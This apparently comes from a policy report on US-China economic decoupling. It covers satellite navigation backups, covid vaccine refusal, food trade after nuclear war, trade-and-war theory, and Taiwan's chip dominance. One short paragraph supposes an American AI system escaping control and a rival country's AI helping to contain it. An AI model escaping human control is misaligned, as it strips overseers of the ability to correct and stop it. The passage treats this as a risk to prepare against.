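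A receiver that can see more satellites than it needs can discard a measurement that disagrees with the rest. But the usual version of this check assumes that only one satellite is wrong at a time, and in 2014 a whole constellation was wrong at once. A system that stops is much easier to replace than one that keeps giving plausible wrong answers. If two systems disagree, a user needs a third source to tell which is right. Receivers can now compare four constellations, and many phones also download predicted orbits over the internet.

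The compatibility that makes an alternative easy to adopt can also make it fail at the same time as the original, though. GPS, Galileo and BeiDou share a frequency, so one jammer can block all three. A solar storm could also disturb every system at once.

BeiDou has also freed China's military from relying on GPS. Before BeiDou was complete, a 2000 agreement allowed China to build weapons guided by GLONASS, according to NDU Press (2022), but that meant depending on Russia. The United States can no longer disable the guidance of Chinese missiles by withholding GPS, although it can still try to jam BeiDou. A civilian navigation outage would be costly but hardly a global catastrophe, whereas a war between the two countries could be one. So the loss of American military leverage may matter more for catastrophic risk than the civilian backup does.

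### Covid-19 vaccines

During the covid-19 pandemic, China did not accept a useful foreign alternative to its own vaccines. Its main vaccines, from Sinovac and Sinopharm, contained killed virus. The vaccine from the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer used mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make one of the virus's proteins. If either method had failed completely, the other could in principle have replaced it.

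The Chinese company Fosun Pharma licensed the BioNTech vaccine early in the pandemic and planned to distribute 100 million doses. McGregor (2021) writes in *1.4 billion doses later, China is realizing it may need mRNA COVID vaccines* that Chinese regulators had reportedly finished reviewing it by July 2021. Approval would also have let Fosun make a billion doses a year in China, but it never came. One expert whom McGregor quotes thought the government feared that approving a foreign vaccine would make people doubt the Chinese ones.

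China ended its zero-covid policy in December 2022. BioNTech (2022) announced that about 11,500 vaccine doses arrived that month for Germans living in the country. In return, Germany allowed Chinese nationals there to receive Sinovac's vaccine, according to Fortune (2022). The United States repeatedly offered China mRNA vaccines and suggested indirect ways of supplying them to avoid embarrassing Beijing. Fortune's *China keeps rejecting America’s offer to send COVID vaccines as cases spiral* (2023) reports that Chinese officials replied each time that they had the situation under control. The European Union also offered free vaccines, according to the South China Morning Post.

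How much this refusal cost depends on how much better the foreign vaccine was. The best evidence comes from Hong Kong, where residents could choose between BioNTech's vaccine and Sinovac's CoronaVac. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac vaccinations against mortality and severe complications*, compared people who died in the Omicron wave of early 2022 with similar people who did not. For those aged 65 and over, the estimated reductions in the risk of death were:

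| Doses | BioNTech | CoronaVac |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| Two | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Three | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After two doses, someone with CoronaVac had about 2.7 times the remaining risk of someone with BioNTech's vaccine, but after three the remaining risk was small with either. *Vaccine effectiveness of two and three doses of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac* (McMenamin, Nealon and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern. Among people over 80, two doses of BioNTech's vaccine reduced deaths by 88% and two of CoronaVac by 67%, but three doses of either gave very high protection. People chose their own vaccine, so the groups may have differed in ways neither study could adjust for.

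### The vaccine or the number of people who took it?

Roughly nine in ten people in mainland China caught covid in the wave after zero-covid ended. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number normally expected. The estimates ranged from 0.71 million to 1.87 million, while the official count of covid deaths in hospital was about 81,000.

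National death records were not available, so researchers based the four estimates on a household survey, obituaries or internet searches about death and funerals. They also disagreed about how many people would have died anyway. The lowest estimate assumed 2.2 million ordinary deaths over three months, and the highest assumed 1.3 million over two months among people aged 30 and over. So nobody knows the toll to within a factor of two, though it was clearly far above the official figure.

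Many of the people at greatest risk had not had enough doses of any vaccine. In November 2022, about 66% of people over 80 had completed the basic course and 40% had also had a booster, according to China Daily. *COVID‐19 vaccine hesitancy of older people in China* explains that the authorities at first left older people out of the programme because they lacked trial data for that age group. Later, vaccinators still turned some away because of other illnesses.

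Combining those rates with the Hong Kong results suggests that the number of doses people over 80 received mattered more than which vaccine they received. Giving the same people the same number of BioNTech doses instead of CoronaVac would have cut deaths in that age group by about 12%, while giving everyone over 80 three doses of CoronaVac would have cut them by about 89%. These rough estimates assume that everyone over 80 was equally likely to be infected, and they count anyone without a full course as unvaccinated.

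If the 12% cut applied at all ages, it would still mean between 85,000 and 225,000 fewer deaths. The cut could be larger if CoronaVac's protection faded faster, or if a foreign vaccine had attracted people who distrusted the domestic ones. It could be smaller if approving a foreign vaccine had damaged confidence in vaccines generally.

*Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022), published before the wave, also found that uptake mattered more than the type of vaccine. It projected 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked, about three-quarters of them among unvaccinated people over 60. Vaccinating the 52 million people in that group reduced deaths by 61%. Switching from a killed-virus booster to one made from part of the virus's protein made little difference, though it reduced deaths by 8% if Omicron escaped immunity more easily. But in the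 main version of the model, both boosters were assumed to be equally good at preventing deaths, so a small difference was almost inevitable.

An alternative has to reach the people who need it, as well as win their government's approval. Hong Kong's government approved both vaccines, but by January 2022 only 18% of residents aged 80 or over had received two doses of either, and the city went on to have the highest covid death rate in the world. In the study by Yan and colleagues, about two-thirds of the people over 65 who died were unvaccinated.

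China did accept a foreign covid treatment, Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid, which it approved in February 2022. It had no covid antiviral pill of its own, so the approval did not threaten the reputation of a domestic product. By January 2023 China needed such drugs more urgently than new vaccines, because the virus had already spread throughout the country and vaccination takes time to work. In the model by Cai and colleagues, promptly giving antivirals to every patient with symptoms would have prevented 89% of deaths, although no health service could have managed that.

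Having different kinds of vaccine helped the rest of the world much more. Killed-virus vaccines made up almost half of covid doses given worldwide. They keep in an ordinary refrigerator, and many poorer countries could get them in 2021, when rich countries had bought most of the mRNA supply and India had restricted vaccine exports. A second programme can therefore save many lives even if the two rivals refuse to use each other's products.

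Rivals have shared vaccines before. In 1959 Soviet scientists gave millions of children a live polio vaccine developed by the American researcher Albert Sabin, while the United States was using a different one. American regulators licensed Sabin's vaccine in the early 1960s, after an American expert had checked the Soviet trials for the World Health Organization. Both sides accepted the vaccine despite the Cold War, perhaps because both could claim some of the credit.

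### Food after a nuclear war

Food is easier to substitute than vaccines, because hungry people will generally eat foreign wheat and it requires no special equipment. But after a global disaster there may be little to export, and governments may keep what they have.

Smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country could produce. They assumed that international trade in food stopped, and that each country fed as many of its people as it could keep alive and gave the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second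 year. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would leave more than 5 billion without food.

Trade would help most after the smaller war. In that scenario the world's crops provided about 7% fewer calories, a record fall, but the world now has enough food to feed everyone through such a loss if countries shared it. Most of the 255 million deaths would therefore happen because food did not reach the people who needed it. After the largest war, crop production fell by about 90% at its worst, and trade alone could not make up for that.

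These numbers depend heavily on the amount of soot, which scientists dispute. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued in 2018 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, where it can linger. If so, harvests would fall less, and keeping trade going would matter more relative to other measures.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn et al., 2025) examines trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. In this scenario, most countries lose between half and all of their imports because the main exporters, many of them in the cooler north, lose so much of their own harvest. Willingness to trade would therefore not be enough, and export bans would make things worse, as they did in 2007–2008, when India, Vietnam and others restricted rice sales and the world price roughly tripled.

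People could also produce food in other ways. Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, modelled measures such as moving crops to warmer places, growing seaweed and making sugar from plant fibre, and found that these measures and continued trade could together greatly reduce the famine. Both would need working factories, ships and payments among countries that might just have been at war.

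There is also a case for self-sufficiency. If the remaining food could keep only a quarter of the world alive, dividing it equally might kill almost everyone. A few places that could feed themselves and keep others out might then save more people than a fully connected world would. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2023) compared 38 island countries and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most likely to keep producing enough food. Their self-sufficiency would mainly protect against extinction, since these islands hold well under 1% of the world's people.

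An island refuge would still need much that it now imports. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farms rely on foreign fuel as well as foreign machinery. To survive alone, it would need stockpiles, spare parts and perhaps a way to make fuel from crops. It can prepare for this without giving up trade. New Zealand grows several times the food its people eat because it sells most of it abroad, and if it had traded less to become self-sufficient, it would probably have a smaller surplus to rely on in a crisis.

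### Keeping an alternative usable

After decoupling, one country may still be able to use the other's alternative if its owner publishes what others need to adopt it. China's BeiDou navigation system is independent of GPS, yet an American phone can receive its civilian signal without China's permission. Similarly, someone who has already downloaded an open-weight AI model can keep using it. The exemption for public technology in China's draft export list would preserve this kind of backup, but a ban on publishing future models would not.

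A country that cannot make advanced chips gains little from a published design, and a factory cannot quickly switch to a rival's lithography machines if they don't fit the rest of its production line. Export controls on parts and maintenance are especially damaging because they can disable equipment that a country already has. Open standards for connecting chips and moving software between them would make switching easier, but a flaw in a widely used standard could affect both countries.

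Agreements that governments make before an emergency can make it easier for one country to offer its alternative and for the other to accept it. Regulators could, for example, review a rival's vaccine in advance and agree on the conditions for using it. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the organisation during a pandemic. However, governments left the details to a separate annex, and the United States, which was leaving the organisation, did not take part.

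China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of south-east Asia have pledged 787,000 tonnes of rice to a shared emergency reserve. Together they eat roughly that much in a day, so the reserve is useful after a typhoon but would make little difference after a nuclear war. Governments may also break such promises when their own people are hungry, so stocks already in the country that needs them are safer than a promise of future exports.

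Acceptance would probably be the hardest condition to meet in an AI emergency. If an American system escaped control and a Chinese one could help stop it, American officials would have to give the Chinese system access to the affected networks, perhaps within hours. Several US agencies have banned DeepSeek's models from their devices for much more ordinary reasons. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American model. The two countries could test specific defensive tools together beforehand and agree on how to switch them off. Without preparation like this, an AI that remains under control in one country may be of little use to the other.

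## Whether economic dependence prevents war

If decoupling made a war between the United States and China more likely, that could outweigh its benefits for variety and backups. Such a war could kill a large share of humanity if it turned nuclear, and it would end joint work on most other dangers. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that competition between powerful states probably raises catastrophic risk in several ways, including through war and accidents, but that the size of these effects and even the direction of some are uncertain. Nedal, in *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, considers a general nuclear war unlikely but thinks the risk is growing, partly because deterrence is harder with more nuclear powers.

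The belief that trade prevents war is old. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", and the British journalist Norman Angell argued a few years before the First World War that economic ties had made war between great powers futile, though not impossible. The war therefore did not refute Angell, but it made people much less confident that leaders would recognize that war was futile.

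### How trade could prevent a war or cause one

The simplest argument that economic dependence prevents war is that countries lose trade with each other if they fight. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, found that a military conflict cut trade between the two sides by more than 35%, and trade took about 17 years to recover. The loss can be smaller when merchants find a way around the fighting. *Come sail your ships around me* reports that Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea sharply reduced trade along the Suez route, but it rebounded within months.

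It isn't obvious why a known cost should prevent war, since nearly every war leaves the two sides worse off together than a settlement would have. Martin and colleagues treat war as a failure of bargaining. Each leader knows best what a war would cost his or her own country, and has a reason to make that cost sound small in order to get a better deal. If both exaggerate, they can miss a settlement that would have suited them both. When two countries are alike, the model's formula reduces to:

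P(a dispute becomes a war) = 1 − (g/V)²

Here g is how much better off each country is at peace than at war, and V measures how unsure each is about the other's costs. If V is 20% and g is 18%, then 19% of disputes end in war. If the two countries trade less and g drops to 17%, about 28% do.

Some theorists don't expect trade to reduce conflict. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, noted that the latest formal models predicted a negligible effect, and that one important model predicted more conflict. If a country depends too heavily on trade to risk a war, a rival who knows this may demand more from it.

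Trade also gives governments a way to show resolve without using force. A government's claim that an issue matters to it is more believable when it gives up profitable trade over that issue. Trump answered China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 by threatening a 100% tariff, and the truce followed within weeks. Two countries with no economic ties left to cut would have fewer such warnings to give. The statistical evidence for this is stronger for financial ties than for trade in goods.

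But a country that depends on foreign oil or food may feel vulnerable and seize what it can't be sure of buying. The attacker may well be the weaker country. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) reviews political scientists' explanations for why weaker countries attack, including fear that their position will get even worse and a belief that attackers have the advantage.

Governments can also use dependence to coerce each other, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence. Global networks for payments, data and components tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with power over a hub can spy on what passes through it or shut a rival out. In 2012, for example, Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the main system for messages between banks. A country targeted in this way may become more hostile and try to build its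 own hub.

Coercion of this kind might also replace violence. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* used a database of news events to separate fighting, military posturing, sanctions and ordinary diplomatic quarrels, and found that governments had steadily replaced military confrontation with economic pressure over the past decade. The shift is reassuring if economic pressure settles disputes, but much less so if it leads to war.

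### What leaders expect to happen to trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland uses his trade-expectations theory to try to reconcile these arguments. He argues that a dependent country has good reason to keep the peace if its leaders expect trade to continue, but may have reason to fight if they expect to lose it.

Suppose that trade is worth B to a country while it lasts, that being cut off would cost it C, and that its leaders think trade will continue with probability q. Then:

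Value of staying at peace = qB − (1 − q)C

In a hypothetical example, a moderately dependent country has B = 10 and C = 20, and a heavily dependent one has B = 20 and C = 40. Either could seize what it needs by force, and would end up at −5 after its losses in the war.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, moderate dependence | Value of peace, heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 14 |
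| 55% | −3.5 | −7 |

Economic dependence strengthens the effect of leaders' expectations about future trade. When leaders are 90% sure of future trade, a heavily dependent country has more to lose by fighting than a moderately dependent one. When they are only 55% sure, the heavily dependent country does better by going to war, while the moderately dependent country still does better at peace.

Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power history, and Responsible Statecraft quotes his conclusion that interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them. Copeland himself judged how strong each cause was, so this isn't a success rate in the usual sense. A review in Law & Liberty favors using the theory to raise questions about why wars happen over testing it as a model. Hu (2021) points out that the theory assumes states care mainly about security, rather than welfare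 or glory. A government that wants territory for national pride might fight for it regardless of what it expected to happen to trade.

If Copeland is right, the volume of trade between the United States and China matters less than how far each can rely on it. Recent policy has made it hard to rely on. Policy on the H200 chip has reversed repeatedly, and China's newer rare-earth controls have been suspended only temporarily. A smaller volume of trade might do more to prevent war if both countries trusted it to continue.

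### The First World War and the fear of blockade

Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1914, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. Within a week of the first declarations of war, Germany was fighting both countries. The simplest version of the theory that trade prevents war implies that this should have been very unlikely.

Defenders of the theory reply that the war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had already decoupled. Austria-Hungary used to buy the great majority of Serbia's exports, but in 1906 it closed its border to Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for moving closer to other countries. Serbia found other buyers, and by 1914 neither country had much trade with the other to lose. But they also had a bitter quarrel over Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary annexed in 1908, so the lost trade may have mattered little. Defenders must also explain why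 Germany and Russia, which had a great deal of trade to lose, joined in.

Part of Copeland's answer is that German leaders feared losing access to trade. Their industries needed foreign ore, oil and markets, and much of the world belonged to empires that might shut them out. They also feared Russia's growing army and railways, a military concern that would have existed without any trade. It is hard to tell from one war how much each fear contributed.

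The First World War then gave governments a stronger reason to fear dependence. The Allied blockade contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths in central Europe, and afterwards the League of Nations planned to use blockades against aggressors. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that this threat unintentionally led governments that thought they might face a blockade to try to make themselves immune to it, and that some concluded they needed more territory to do so.

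In 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, but left out oil. Italy won the war and turned towards self-sufficiency. Germany, which had watched this, launched a Four-Year Plan in 1936 to replace imported fuel, rubber and ore. German chemists made petrol from coal, but never enough, and the Nazi leadership expected to get the rest by conquest in the east.

Mulder shows that self-sufficiency and aggression can reinforce each other, because a country preparing to survive a blockade looks much like a country preparing for war. His argument does not imply that sanctions caused the Second World War, since Hitler wanted land in the east long before the League penalised Italy. A similar cycle may now be under way between the United States and China. Solingen describes American and allied restrictions as a reaction to China's policy of relying on its own supply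 chains, while Chinese officials describe that policy as a reaction to the restrictions.

One big difference is that China is trying to replace foreign chips by engineering its own, whereas Japan and Germany wanted oil and farmland that were in other countries.

### Japan and the oil embargo

In 1941 Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States had already restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal. But it went on selling ordinary oil, partly because it feared that a complete embargo would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies for their oil.

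In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and American officials then refused to release the money for Japan to buy oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities followed. Japan had enough oil in storage for roughly two years, or less if it went to war. That December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded south-east Asia, and by the following March it held the Dutch oil fields.

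Japan is the best case for Copeland's theory. It was no more dependent on American oil in August than in June, but its expectations of future trade had collapsed. Responsible Statecraft summarises his view that Japan tried hard to make peace with the United States until the embargo pushed its leaders into a desperate gamble.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all oil to Japan or his officials went further than he intended. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that dated back two decades. Either way, Japanese leaders had to plan as if the oil would not return.

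The US oil embargo explains when Japan attacked the United States better than it explains why Japan was conquering its neighbours. Japan could probably have regained the oil by withdrawing from Indochina and China, but its leaders refused. If the United States had kept selling, it would have been supplying Japan's war in China. A government in that position has no safe choice, and reducing dependence before a crisis might have been better for both sides.

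Chip controls put much less time pressure on a country than an oil embargo. A navy without oil stops within months, but a data centre can keep running for years on the chips it already has. China also makes some advanced chips. A sudden ban on goods that an economy quickly uses up, such as fuel, food or fertiliser, would be closer to the Japanese case than anything either government has done so far.

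### What the statistics can tell

Countries that get on well trade more and fight less, so a simple comparison can't show whether trade prevents conflict. The best recent attempt to get round this problem is *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, when air freight was becoming much cheaper. This helped pairs most when the sea route between them was much longer than the direct flight. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are about 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but under 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so they gained little. Governments did not choose these differences in distance, and the pairs whose trade grew because of them became less likely to fight.

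CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the study's authors, estimates that doubling trade reduces conflict by about 30%. The effect was largest in east and south-east Asia. More trade also made governments less likely to see each other as strategic rivals. The result held up when the researchers looked instead at the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Europe and east Asia.

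If the relationship also holds in reverse, halving trade would raise the chance of conflict by about 43%. That may be too simple, because cheaper flights also carried tourists, students and business people, who might promote peace even without trade. And a government that stops trade on purpose is likely to cause more resentment than a decline in trade caused by expensive flights.

Earlier researchers had to rely on statistical controls. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) used data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They estimated that a pair in which both countries depended on trade with each other was 43% less likely to have a military dispute in a given year than a typical pair. After they controlled for a pair's earlier disputes, past trade still helped to predict later ones, especially those in which soldiers died.

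Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870–1938. Low to moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive trade was associated with more. Dependence had no detectable effect on wars, but the data included only 14 wars, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Part of the disagreement is about distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to fight about, so trade can appear to cause conflict if researchers don't account for how far apart two countries are. Martin and colleagues complain that Barbieri left distance out, although she did account for shared borders. A decade later, two more studies found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed both studies in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) and concluded that one had left out distance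 and the other had not properly accounted for countries' size. After correcting both problems, they found that trade did reduce conflict.

Trade probably makes an average pair of countries somewhat less likely to fight, but this is weak evidence about a war between the United States and China, because most of the "conflicts" in these studies are small. In the main sample that Martin and colleagues used, only 134 of 1,150 were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths, and about a quarter involved no more than a display of force. The records also have gaps. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) had to leave out most of the pairs that fought in Korea, the one war in which American and Chinese armies have fought each other, because trade figures were missing. They think this makes their estimates understate how much trade reduces conflict, because most of those pairs were not trading.

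### Trade with everyone else

When two countries stop trading with each other, they usually trade more with others, and Martin and colleagues think this has its own effect on war. A country with many other suppliers loses less by fighting any one of them. They used their estimates for 1950–2000 to ask how likely conflicts would have been in 2000 if trade had still been at its 1970 level:

| Trade | Yearly chance of conflict, countries under 1,000 km apart | Countries over 5,000 km apart |
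|---|---|---|
| As it was in 2000 | 3.31% | 0.03% |
| With each other as in 1970 | 4.63% | 0.04% |
| With everyone else as in 1970 | 1.93% | 0.02% |
| Both as in 1970 | 2.74% | 0.02% |

Growth in trade between neighbouring countries made conflict between them less likely, but growth in their trade with everyone else made it more likely by a larger amount, so globalisation as a whole raised the risk by about a fifth. If so, decoupling is worse for peace than a general fall in trade. When the United States buys from Vietnam and Mexico instead of China, both the lost trade with China and the added trade with other countries make a break with China cheaper.

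When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, trade between the two was no longer associated with a lower risk of war, but trade with other countries was still associated with a higher one. They attribute the first result to poor trade records for countries in conflict. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun disagree about trade with third countries. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), they report from 243,225 observations of pairs of countries, covering the same years, that openness to the whole world also promotes peace, especially between countries that are far apart. One possible reason, according to the Cato Institute, is that other countries prefer to do business with a peaceful partner, so a country that goes to war could lose trade with all of them.

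For the United States and China, the first column may be a better guide to the direction of the effect, even though Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart and so fall in the last column, where every number is tiny. Distance matters in the theory of Martin and colleagues because distant countries seldom have disputes, but the United States and China have many, including one over Taiwan.

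### Decoupling in a model of the two countries

In *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025), two of the same economists and a coauthor apply the bargaining theory to the United States and China. They build it into a model of world trade and consider a hypothetical conventional war that reduces each side's output by 13% and disrupts its trade. The estimated US loss was largest for a war in 2014, at 14.4% of consumption. Only about 1.3 percentage points of that came from trade ties, and most of the rest was war damage.

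In the model, making Chinese goods 25% more expensive to import into the United States in 2018 cut Chinese exports there by about two-thirds. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell from 100% to about 97%, because war would cost both countries slightly less, even though China had not imposed any tariffs. Méjean's summary, on the page for VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*, is that a tariff increase of 20 percentage points raises the probability of war by 2%.

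These chances are per dispute, not per year. If five such disputes arose, a 3% chance in each would compound to about 14% overall, which is a large risk to take over a tariff.

But nobody measured the 3%. It depends on how badly American and Chinese leaders misjudge each other. Mayer and colleagues had no data on this, so they picked a value that made a peaceful settlement certain in 2018. When they tried values that put the starting chance of a settlement at 70% or lower, modest decoupling left the United States better off in terms of consumption. War was then so likely that reducing the losses it would cause outweighed the increase in its probability. Anyone mainly worried about catastrophe would care more about that increase.

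The model also helps explain why decoupling appeals to governments. Decoupling can improve a country's bargaining position, even while making the bargaining more likely to fail. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose from a war than the United States did, and in the model it made concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. By 2015 these concessions had vanished because the United States had come to depend more on China.

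### What the countries trade

All these studies count a dollar of oil the same as a dollar of chipmaking equipment, but Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think what matters most is whether a country could replace the goods or capture them. Russia redirected its energy exports after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the threat of losing its customers did not deter it. Japan could get oil by capturing oil fields. But no country can capture the whole supply chain for advanced chips, because the machines, chemicals and software come from so many places. In their view, a country that exports $10 billion of steel is far more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable optics.

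Pham and Scholten's study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests whether economic dependence prevents war. It applies qualitative comparative analysis to all international crises to find which combinations of conditions go with escalation and which go with restraint. Pham and Scholten conclude that complex supply chains are on the whole good for peace, and that moving production home can unintentionally harm it. The method doesn't estimate an average effect, so the study can't show how large the benefit or harm is. The study also can't easily rule out that countries build such supply chains mainly with partners they already expect to stay at peace with.

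If the trade ties that are hardest to replace do the most to prevent war, de-risking may be more dangerous than broad decoupling, although it is usually considered safer because it leaves most trade alone. De-risking removes precisely those ties, whereas a tariff on furniture might affect far more trade but make much less difference to a decision to fight.

Once a supplier imposes an export control, it can also no longer deter a country by threatening to impose it. China has never been allowed to buy EUV machines, so it can't lose access to them by going to war. It could still lose spare parts and servicing for the older machines its factories rely on, which may be an argument for continuing to provide both. But chips from those factories could also strengthen China's military, which might make China more willing to fight.

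### The Cold War and nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, although they hardly traded. Sales to the Soviet Union rarely made up much more than 2% of American exports. Anyone who thinks that decoupling leads to war has to explain this.

Copeland's theory offers a partial explanation. The Soviet Union had its own oil, gas and minerals, so the West could not cripple it by cutting off supplies, as the United States had done to Japan. Soviet leaders had little trade to protect and little reason to seize supplies. Two countries that have never depended on each other may be quite safe. The danger would come during decoupling, when each country still needs the other but expects to be cut off, as the United States and China do now.

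Nuclear weapons are a more obvious explanation for the absence of war than trade is. If a war might destroy both countries, losing some trade adds little to the reasons to avoid it. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, trade ties account for about 9% of the cost of war to the United States. If the war halved consumption, which is mild for a nuclear war, the same ties would account for less than 3%.

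By this reasoning, trade would be almost irrelevant if leaders were deciding whether to start a nuclear war. But they are more likely to choose something smaller, such as a blockade or the seizure of an island, and hope that the conflict stays small. Nuclear weapons deter such actions less, because the attacker may not believe that anyone would use them over an island. The loss of trade is a believable consequence even of a limited conflict. So trade may still prevent the first steps towards a nuclear war, though it could not prevent one started by a false alarm.

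Trade between the Soviet Union and China collapsed in the 1960s after their alliance broke down, and in 1969 their troops fought on the border. Neither their nuclear weapons nor their economic separation prevented the fighting. The political quarrel probably caused both the loss of trade and the fighting.

Luck may also explain why the Cold War did not become a nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years would have been 64%, and at 2% a year it would have been 40%. Avoiding one for that long is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. Nedal points out that some wars between the superpowers' allies came close to becoming general wars. He thinks such a war could be harder to contain today, with more countries involved and less time to respond.

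### Delaying a rival's rise

Some people support chip controls because they think war is most likely when a rising power catches up with the leading one. This idea is known as power-transition theory, and the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed it. When the leader is much stronger, the weaker country won't dare to challenge it, and the leader can get its way without fighting. When the two are nearly equal, each may think it can win. Oneal and Russett, who mostly stress trade and democracy, accept that overwhelming power on one side makes conflict less likely. If controls hold back China's technology, they might postpone the dangerous period or prevent it.

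Rising powers have overtaken leading ones too few times to test the theory well. Germany's rise ended in war with Britain, but the United States overtook Britain at around the same time and the two became allies.

Slowing a rival's growth can also prolong the period when the two economies are nearly equal, a drawback that supporters tend to overlook. Suppose the rival's economy is 65% as large as the leader's and grows by 5% a year, while the leader's grows by 2%. It catches up in about 15 years. If controls reduce its growth to 4%, it catches up in about 22 years, but the time it spends between 80% and 120% of the leader's size also increases, from 14 years to 21. If near-equality makes war likely, the controls postpone the danger but make it last 50% longer. They help only if the extra years before it starts are used well, or if the rival never catches up.

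The rival may also attack early if it expects to grow weaker. By late 1941 the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme, and Japanese planners expected their navy to shrink from about 70% of the American fleet's size to about 30% by 1944. Japan's oil was also running out, so they concluded that if they were going to fight, they had to do it soon. In 1914 some German generals reasoned the same way about Russia, whose army was due to complete a major expansion by 1917.

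Much therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders expect Chinese companies to replace the chips blocked by export controls within a few years. If they do, they have reason to wait, because attacking now would throw away an improving position. They would have more reason to act early, whether by war or by sabotaging American AI projects, if they thought the controls were working and would never end, which is what the controls' supporters hope to achieve.

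## Chip dependence and the risk of war over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for the United States and China to fight, and it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan and deliberately leaves open whether it would, but Chinese leaders have to allow for the possibility. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so if chip policy changed the odds of this war even slightly, it would matter a good deal for catastrophic risk.

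### Who can make the best chips

The usual claim is that Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) puts its share at 90–92% of the capacity for logic chips, which do calculations, below 10 nanometres. Chipmakers label each generation with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. But the 92% figure comes from an industry study of the factories that existed in 2019.

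*Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) quotes a forecast that in 2029 Taiwan will have 61% of world capacity for chips of 6 nanometres and below, the United States 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7% and China 1%. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, has an obvious reason to stress the island's importance, but even these figures imply that its share is falling.

Much of the American growth will come from TSMC's plants in Arizona. In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The plan includes 12 American plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). On the earnings call, TSMC said it was building 13 advanced plants in Taiwan. It will also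 make 3-nanometre chips in Japan, while its German plant will make older types of chip for carmakers and other industrial customers.

American officials hope for a much faster shift. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge manufacturing by the time the administration leaves office (*Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'*, The Star, 2026). Taiwan's economics ministry expects about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity to be in Taiwan in 2030, and about 80% in 2036. The ministry made that estimate before TSMC's July announcement, so the American share may be somewhat higher. But TSMC has given no schedule for the extra plants, and each takes two or three years to build.

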